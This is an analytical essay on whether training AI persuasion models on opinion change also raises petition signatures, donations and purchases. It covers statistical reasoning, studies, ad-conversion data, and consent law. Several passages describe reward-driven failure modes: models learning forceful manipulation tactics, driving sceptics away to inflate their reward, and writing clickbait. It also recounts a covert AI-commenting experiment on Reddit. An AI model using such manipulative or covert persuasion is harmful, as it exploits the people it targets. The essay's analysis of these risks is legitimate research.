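Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that research on opinions may be a poor guide to behavior. Before accepting this, it is worth checking how strong a relationship their data could have missed. Each group's effect is an estimate with some random error, and random error usually makes two sets of estimates look less related than the true effects are. This is called attenuation. If the errors in the two sets are unrelated,

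r ≈ ρ × √(R₁ × R₂)

where r is the correlation between the estimates and ρ is the correlation between the true effects. R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets, meaning the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences rather than chance.

In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) examined 262 business experiments in which the long-term measure of success had a reliability of only 0.104. At that reliability, even a perfectly measured proxy that tracked the true effects exactly would have an expected correlation of only √0.104, or 0.32, with the estimated effects.

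The March petition experiment was much more precise, with about 1,000 people per strategy. The researchers tested whether all eight strategies had the same effect on signing, using a statistic that would average 7 if they did. Its value was 22.42, so chance accounts for roughly 7/22.42, or 31%, of the variance in the estimated effects, and their reliability is about 0.69. The effects on petition support varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, so their reliability was probably around 0.9. With these reliabilities, even a perfect true correlation would produce a correlation of only about √(0.69 × 0.9), or 0.79, between the estimates. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.18 by 0.79 to correct for this raises it only to 0.23.

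The September experiment had about 430 people per group, which makes the random variance more than twice as large as in March. If the true effects varied as much as they did in March, the reliabilities would be about 0.49 for signing and 0.79 for support, and a perfect true correlation would produce a measured correlation of 0.62.

Attenuation is therefore a fairly modest problem here, at least in March, and the small number of groups is a bigger one. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals from the standard formula for a correlation.

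| Experiment | Groups | Observed correlation | 95% confidence interval | Expected if the true correlation were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 | 0.62 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 | 0.68 |

Each experiment alone provides little evidence about the true correlation. Together, they suggest that it is probably below about 0.75, if the estimated reliabilities are right and both experiments reflect the same underlying relationship. The data are compatible with a correlation of 0.5, zero or a moderately negative value. If the true effects on signing varied less in September than in March, the data rule out even fewer values.

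Noise can also push a correlation up. The same people supplied both outcomes, so if a group happens to contain many easily persuaded people, its measured effects on opinions and on signing may both be too high. With r_e as the correlation between the errors, the fuller formula is

r = ρ × √(R₁R₂) + r_e × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

If r_e were 0.2, the second term would add about 0.07 to the September correlation, more than the observed value of 0.05. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that adding more experiments doesn't remove this sort of bias if each one is as noisy as before. They developed corrections for use at Netflix.

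Provenzano avoids the shared errors by randomly splitting each experiment's customers in half and comparing the effect on one outcome in one half with the effect on the other outcome in the other half. Hackenburg and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could do the same for the petitions. This would remove the shared error, but there would still be only 23 groups.

The factual prompt is firmer evidence than the overall correlation that a strategy can do well on opinions and poorly on signatures. In March it was among the best for opinions, but its effect on signing was about four points below the average of the other seven strategies (roughly two and a half standard errors). The researchers had planned to examine the role of information before they collected the March data, so they did not just pick the most surprising result. A developer who chose among these prompts by opinion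 change would quite likely have chosen the worst one for signatures.

### The range of messages matters

A correlation also depends on which messages a study includes. All the strategies in the March experiment came from capable models with carefully written instructions. Every one beat the neutral control conversation on signing, and most beat it on opinions. Counting the control as a ninth strategy, with an effect of zero on both outcomes, would therefore raise the correlation from 0.18 to about 0.6, based on the published averages and ranges.

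Early in training, a model's drafts would probably range from very poor to good, and almost any outcome could be used to identify the very poor ones. Later, when all the drafts are competent, rewarding opinion change might no longer do much to increase signatures. The choice of outcome would then matter most late in training, when the differences between drafts are small and therefore hardest to measure.

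The comparison with professional canvassers fits this pattern. AI beat them at changing opinions and raising donations, but a frontier model and a human fundraiser differ far more than two drafts from the same model do. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the model for the donation experiment because it had consistently done best in the earlier opinion experiments. They did not compare it with other models on donations, so nobody knows whether it was the best at raising them.

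### Persuasion and mobilization

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing minds, from mobilization, which means getting people who already agree to act. An exploratory analysis of the petition experiments fits this distinction. The effects on opinions came mostly from people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on actions mostly from people who did. Supporters who had already chosen 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale had little room to move up, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this ceiling effect and report that it did not explain the difference.

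A simple model shows how the two kinds of effect can come apart. Suppose that only people who agree with a petition sign it. If a is the share of people who agree and q is the share of those people who sign, then

share who sign = a × q

Suppose 60% of people agree with a petition on free school meals and 20% of those supporters sign it, so 12% of people sign. A message full of facts raises agreement to 66%. If 20% of supporters still sign, 13.2% of people now sign, an increase of 1.2 points. Another message changes nobody's mind but gets supporters to sign straight away, which raises the share of supporters who sign to 40%. Now 24% of people sign, an increase of 12 points. A reward for signatures would strongly favor this second message, even though a reward for opinion change would favor the first.

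With a different audience, changing opinions can add more signatures than mobilizing existing supporters. If only 10% of people agree and 80% of them already sign, 8% sign overall, and getting the remaining supporters to sign would add only two points. A message that raised agreement to 20% would add eight points if the new supporters signed at the same rate. Whether opinions are a good proxy for actions therefore depends partly on who receives the message.

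A charity's mailing list consists mostly of people who like the charity, and the Obama campaign's fundraising emails went to people who had signed up for them. A model trained on donations from such lists would mainly learn to mobilize supporters. It might learn to set a deadline, ask for a particular amount or make the next step easy, but it would get little training in answering opponents' objections. It could therefore persuade undecided voters less well than a campaign expected.

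A reward for opinion change would favor conversations that teach people something, or seem to. Conversations with firm supporters would earn little, because their answers can hardly rise. The earlier political experiments showed that putting more claims into a conversation can make the claims less accurate. A reward for signatures might reduce the pressure to add claims, since extra information didn't seem to produce more signatures. But it could encourage other strategies, such as those in the March experiment, which included making people imagine how they would regret not acting and telling them that they were the kind of person who acts on their values. A model rewarded only for signatures could learn to use such methods more forcefully than most people would welcome.

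Rewarding clicks risks training a model to write clickbait. Each outcome would train somewhat different habits, although a clear, relevant message would probably help with every outcome.

### Where opinions and actions agree

Older research on persuasive messages found closer agreement between attitudes and behavior. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe (2021) reviewed 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. He compared effects on attitudes, intentions and behavior within the same studies and found that the messages' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" across the three. Intentions were an especially good guide to behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the review as evidence that effects on attitudes and behavior do not always correspond, but O'Keefe's main conclusion is that they mostly do.

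The two results can be reconciled. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The median of the average effects was small, at about r = 0.10. When nearly all differences are small, they look similar whichever outcome is measured. They also found that the form that works better on average can easily do worse in a particular case. So even when average effects on opinions and actions agree across many studies, the draft of an appeal that changes opinions more may not be the one that prompts more action.

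O'Keefe's finding about intentions could still be useful to a developer. "Do you intend to sign this petition?" is as easy to ask as "Do you support this petition?" and is closer to the action, so the answers may reflect some of the mobilization that a question about support misses. The model could also learn to get promises that people don't keep, so the developer would need to compare intentions with actual signatures from time to time.

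Evidence from charitable giving also suggests that these measures agree. In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 2,000 people $1 each to divide between their favorite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which charity evaluators rate as one of the most effective in the world. Some people talked with an AI model that argued for the malaria charity, some read a fixed message written by AI, and a control group had an unrelated conversation.

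Compared with the control group, the persuasive conversation raised giving to the malaria charity by 46.6% and the fixed message by 28.7%. These are relative increases, so if the control group gave 30 cents, the conversation group would have given about 44 cents. The conversation also shifted people's moral attitudes about giving. A preprint of the same experiment, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, reports a slightly smaller increase for the conversation (45.9%) and presents the result as evidence that people's giving responds to good evidence.

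The donation results differ only partly from the petition results, since AI conversations changed both opinions and actions on average in each case. The donation experiment used just one kind of conversation and one fixed message, so it can't show whether the arguments that changed attitudes most also raised the most money.

The donation decision was also different because participants had to give the whole dollar away. The message needed only to change which charity received it, and facts about how much good each charity does are directly relevant to that choice. Signing a petition took extra effort and required people to give their name and email address. Someone who supports the cause but hesitates to do that may not need more facts about it. Persuading people to donate could therefore be more like changing their opinions when they choose between charities, and more like getting their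 signatures when they choose between giving and keeping the money.

### Different actions may not agree either

Evidence from climate campaigns is mixed on whether one action is a good guide to another. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions in 63 countries and measured their effects on beliefs, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a task that led to trees being planted. None increased effort on the task, and several reduced it. Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that the effects depend on both the audience and the behavior. Rewarding a model for changing beliefs or getting people to share a post would therefore not ensure that more trees were planted.

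In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) found more consistency. They tested 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents and measured public, political and financial advocacy on climate change. The most consistently effective intervention told people that they could achieve something together and that acting would feel good. The researchers report that it raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. So some messages increase more than one kind of action, at least when the actions serve the same cause and require similar things of people.

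### Training on one outcome and testing on another

A direct test would be to train a model on one outcome and then measure another. No one seems to have published an experiment that trained a model on opinion change and measured donations or signatures, or the reverse. Hackenburg and colleagues tested their models on the same outcome that had supplied the training data, and so did Meta.

Alibaba's work on product titles comes closest to showing that training on one measure improves another. Training on clicks also raised revenue, but the extra revenue may only reflect what sellers pay for clicks.

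One prompting strategy has worked for both petitions and donations. Giving concrete evidence of what an individual's action achieves, one of eight strategies in the petition experiments, raised signing. Hackenburg and colleagues then used this strategy for the Save the Children appeal, where the AI raised the average gift by more than the canvassers did. They tested no other strategy on donations, so a different one might have raised more.

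The petition data give a rough idea of what could be lost by using the wrong reward. After allowing for chance, the effects of the eight strategies on signing had a standard deviation of about two points. If effects follow a bell curve and a developer could measure them perfectly, the best of eight strategies would be about 1.4 standard deviations above average, which is worth roughly three extra signatures per 100 people. A developer who chose by opinion change instead would get, on average, ρ times that gain:

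- with a true correlation of 0.75, about 2.2 extra signatures per 100 people;
- with a correlation of 0.25, about 0.7;
- with no correlation, none.

This calculation assumes a choice between existing strategies. Reinforcement learning could push a model further in whatever direction the reward favors, so the losses could be larger. For instance, a model trained to change opinions might fill every reply in a five-turn conversation with facts and never ask for the signature. Training on opinions could then reduce signatures even if the two outcomes were unrelated among the existing strategies.

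A developer could reward several outcomes at once, for example by adding a bonus for each signature to the change in support. Someone would then have to decide how many points of support a signature is worth. A charity trying to get a law changed might value signatures and support about equally, while one that needs money this month would give support almost no weight.

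## Who can collect enough outcomes, and at what cost

Whichever outcome a developer rewards, it needs people whose actions or answers it can record. An advertising platform gets millions of clicks through its normal business, whereas a university usually has to pay for every answer. The table compares five kinds of organization, using rough estimates of volume.

| Organization | Outcomes it can record | Volume | Can it assign messages at random? |
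|---|---|---|---|
| Large ad platform | Clicks, and purchases that advertisers report | Hundreds of millions of clicks | Yes, if it stops its delivery system from choosing the audience |
| Large online seller | Purchases | Thousands to hundreds of thousands in a few months | Yes, in its own emails, app and calls |
| Chat assistant with ads | Clicks and reported purchases, alongside the conversation | Perhaps 200 million clicks a year | Yes, with the same condition as an ad platform |
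| Campaign or charity | Gifts, sign-ups, survey answers | About five gifts per 10,000 emails | Yes, on its own mailing list |
| Researchers with paid participants | Opinion change, signatures, small donations | Tens of thousands of conversations | Yes |

### Platforms and sellers

Meta's training data for AdLlama give an idea of how many outcomes a platform collects. Jiang and colleagues used about 7 million pairs of texts, and Facebook had shown each text at least 2,000 times. If no advertisement had more than five versions, the pairs contained at least 3.5 million different texts, which Facebook had shown at least 7 billion times in total. At a click-through rate of 2.7%, those impressions would have produced about 190 million clicks. Meta didn't have to pay for this data, because advertisers were paying it to show the texts.

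Sellers have fewer outcomes, but they can see purchases directly. The car maker's system that Zhang describes covered 16.5 million leads (potential customers) in its 160-day test. About 1.5% of leads order within 30 days, which implies about 250,000 orders.

That is probably far too high for this test, because the orders Zhang reports for the two groups of sales staff total only about 9,300. The 16.5 million may include the same person more than once, or the staff may never have contacted most of the leads.

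Suppose one message sells 5% more than another, and the seller accepts a 70% chance of identifying the better one. Each training comparison then takes about 460 purchases, so 250,000 purchases would be enough for about 540 comparisons, and 9,300 would be enough for about 20.

Sales also vary over time. Zhang notes that promotions around Chinese New Year can change the number of leads by 40–60% and bring in more casual browsers. A seller therefore has to test competing messages at the same time, or it may reward a message just because it was sent in a good month.

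A company with plenty of conversions may still choose not to train on them, as ByteDance did with its automated caller. Li and colleagues used some verifiable rewards, but these were for factual accuracy. The caller earned a point for correctly filling in a missing detail from a customer's profile or calculating the interest on a loan.

### What advertisers report to ChatGPT

A company that runs ads in its chat assistant can have a record of both the conversation and what the person did next. OpenAI started showing ads below some of ChatGPT's answers in the United States in February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In most campaigns, advertisers either paid per click or had OpenAI's system optimize for an outcome. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October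 (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026), though only adults on the two cheapest plans can see ads.

OpenAI's revenue allows a rough estimate of the number of clicks. Digiday's *In graphic detail* (2026) cites an analyst firm's estimate of about $5 per click, which the firm now thinks may be too high. If all the revenue came from clicks at that price, $1 billion a year would pay for 200 million clicks. If 2% of those clicks led to a purchase, which is only an assumption, there would be 4 million purchases a year.

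OpenAI learns about purchases from the advertisers. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* help page says an advertiser can add a small piece of code to its website or send records from its own server. The records can cover purchases, registrations and sales enquiries. OpenAI counts a recorded action as a conversion if the campaign is tracking that kind of action, it falls within a set period and it can be connected to a click on the ad.

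A code in the ad's link usually connects a purchase to the ad. If the code is missing, OpenAI can match scrambled versions of the contact details the customer typed into the advertiser's website. It may also use overall patterns to estimate how many of the remaining purchases came from ads, and include that estimate in the reported total.

None of these methods shows that the ad caused the purchase. Some outside measurement firms can test for that, according to OpenAI's *Set up Measurement Partner Integrations*. The owner of the financial comparison site BestMoney, a large advertiser, gets over 1% of its finance conversions from ChatGPT ads (Constantin 2026, *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*). Its marketing chief wants to measure "lift, not last click".

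### Whether purchases train the chat model

OpenAI has not said that purchase data trains the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. Its documents describe several uses of the data:

- Under OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* (2026), the company may use conversion data for the "development, provision, and improvement" of its products and services.
- In the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, the stated purposes include measuring and improving the effectiveness of ads.
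- The wording in OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* is a little broader. It covers the effectiveness of OpenAI's services, including showing more relevant ads.

The US policy covers model training separately, saying that OpenAI may train the models behind ChatGPT on what users type and upload unless they opt out. The policy doesn't list advertisers' purchase records as part of that content, but the phrase "improvement of their products or services" is too broad to clearly exclude training the chat model on those records.

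OpenAI promises users in *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads don't influence answers and "run on separate systems from our chat model". Rewarding the chat model for advertisers' sales would be very hard to reconcile with that promise.

OpenAI selects ads partly by their expected outcomes. A separate language model, the orchestrator, reads the conversation and searches for suitable ads. OpenAI trains it to consider first whether an ad would be useful to the person and only then what it is worth to the advertiser, according to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. Choosing between existing ads doesn't by itself teach a model to write more persuasively.

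Advertisers can't easily train on the conversations in which their ads appear. Search Engine Journal reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that they see totals for impressions, clicks, spending and conversions, and that OpenAI doesn't plan to show them the prompts behind their ads. An advertiser can therefore learn which of its headlines sells more, but not what people were discussing when they saw it.

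A newer feature lets online businesses create a Business Agent, which customers talk to inside ChatGPT about the company's products, and some businesses can also run the agent as an ad (Search Engine Roundtable, *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*). Because the conversation itself is the sales message, anyone who could randomly assign customers to different versions of an agent and match the conversations to orders would have the data needed to train an agent with sales as the reward.

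### Campaigns and charities

A charity that sends a weekly appeal to a million subscribers can expect about 500 gifts per mailing, or 26,000 a year, at M+R's average response rate. By the calculation used for the car maker, that is enough for about 56 comparisons between appeals that differ by 5%. The Obama campaign, which had one of the largest lists in politics, had about 5,800 donors in the 18-version test that Showalter describes.

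A company that serves many campaigns is better placed to collect enough outcomes than any one of them. Swayable's archive combines tests from 51 campaigns, and a fundraising agency could also combine its clients' email results if the clients agreed. These results would come from different causes and audiences, so they would be most useful for learning techniques that work across many of them.

Campaigns also can't use ChatGPT's ads to collect more data, because OpenAI doesn't accept political advertising and doesn't place ads near conversations about politics. To measure opinions, campaigns mostly have to pay survey participants, as researchers do.

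### Paying for conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. If each took 9 minutes and participants earned £12 an hour, which is an assumed rate, the pay comes to

56,283 × 9/60 × £12 ≈ £101,000

or £1.80 per conversation. This leaves out recruitment fees, the time people spent answering questions and the cost of running the models. The real bill was probably a good deal higher, but it would still be small for an AI company.

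Researchers can also make some rare outcomes common by paying participants. Few people respond to a fundraising email, but a researcher who gives every participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate can observe a donation decision in every conversation. Bonuses for 56,283 conversations would add about £56,000 to the cost. But people may be more generous with money a researcher has just given them than with their own.

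Appeals are especially cheap to compare by opinion change. If two appeals differ by one point, and the developer adjusts for people's earlier answers as before, about 250 people are enough to pick the better appeal 70% of the time. At £1.80 each, they cost £450. A shop that pays $5 per click and sells to 2% of the people who click spends $250 per purchase. The 460 purchases it needs for a comparison would cost $115,000, although it would keep the profit from those sales.

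A thousand comparisons of opinion change would cost about £450,000, which a well-funded developer could afford. Finding new participants might be harder. One person can discuss several issues, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert persuaders averaged nearly three conversations each. But frequent participants may learn to recognize a persuasive model and may no longer react as newcomers would.

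### People who would not stay

Participants in these studies talked to the model because they were paid to. A voter who gets a message from a campaign's chatbot can close it, so a model that persuades well in ten-minute conversations may have few of them with voters.

Suppose 2% of the people a campaign invites stay for a whole conversation with its chatbot, and it moves their opinions by 9.8 points, the average for frontier models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. If nobody else changes their mind, the average effect on everyone invited is 0.02 × 9.8, or about 0.2 points. Advertisements in the 2020 presidential race moved voting intention by 0.8 points among people who watched them in a survey. The chatbot would need about 8% of those invited to stay to match that. This comparison probably favors the chatbot, since opinions on unfamiliar policies are easier to change than votes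 for president.

Getting more people to stay in the conversation can therefore matter more than making it more persuasive. Training that made the conversation a third more persuasive would raise the average effect from 0.20 to 0.26 points. The campaign could get the same gain by increasing the share of people who stay from 2% to 2.7%, perhaps with a better opening line or a shorter conversation.

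People who leave before the final questions can also distort the reward. Suppose a model moves 50 sympathetic people by 10 points and 50 sceptical people by 2, an average of 6. A pushier model moves the sympathetic people just as far but makes all the sceptics leave. The average among those who remain is 10, so the pushier model gets a higher reward even though it has persuaded fewer people. A developer can avoid this by averaging over everyone who started a conversation and counting those who left as unchanged, unless it can reach them later.

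This problem is smaller for an assistant that people already use for advice. Someone who asks ChatGPT which laptop to buy has chosen to have the conversation and may be close to a purchase. But the person has also chosen the subject, which limits what a seller or campaign could promote in such conversations.

### Free labels on Reddit

Some people publicly report changed opinions without being paid. On r/changemyview, the person who starts a discussion awards a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, University of Zurich researchers describe an experiment from November 2024 to March 2025 that used these awards to measure AI persuasion. They didn't tell users that some comments came from AI.

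The researchers randomly assigned each new discussion to one of three methods. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had won deltas.

Each method produced 16 draft replies, and an AI judge chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner before a semi-automated account posted it.

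| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI with personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI fine-tuned on winning comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The AI comments did far better than the average human comment, but the size of the lead is uncertain. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and excluded 583 that had since disappeared. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's reported success rates are too high.

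Fine-tuning on past outcomes didn't seem to help. The fine-tuned model won deltas about half as often as the models that saw only the post, a gap of roughly two standard errors if the groups were equal in size. The post-only models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 as well as GPT-4o, so fine-tuning was not the only difference. The result still fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that imitating successful conversations added almost nothing. Neither study trained a model by reinforcement learning on the outcome, so neither shows how well that would work.

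The labels were free, but four months of AI comments earned only about 70 deltas, judging by the success rates. That is enough to compare three methods but far too few for a training run. The forum's archive of earlier awards is a larger source, but nobody assigned those comments at random, and some people award deltas much more readily than others.

### Consent and the law

The Zurich researchers had approval from their university's ethics committee and planned to tell the community afterwards. But users couldn't refuse to take part, and a model guessed their ethnicity and politics without asking them. Using these personal details produced a gain of only one point, well within the margin of error. Users never raised suspicions about the accounts, so a less scrupulous developer could probably collect such labels for some time without being noticed.

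Companies that use ordinary purchase data also need a legal basis for it. OpenAI makes advertisers responsible for giving people notice and obtaining any legally required consent before sending conversion data. Many people may not realize how much they have agreed to. OpenAI turned on automatic matching of contact details by default for new websites, and from August 17, 2026 for existing ones, unless the advertiser opted out. It introduced advertising in the European Economic Area and Switzerland without personalized ads.

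European law is stricter about political opinions than about purchases. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, political opinions are a special category of data, which a company can generally process only with explicit consent or under another specific exception. A developer that pays survey participants can ask for that consent at the start, but inferring people's politics from their posts, as in the Reddit experiment, would be much harder to justify.

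Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An ordinary appeal for school meals would fall well outside the ban. But the ban covers techniques that have this effect even if that was not their aim, so a developer that rewards only sales would have to check which techniques its model had learned to use.
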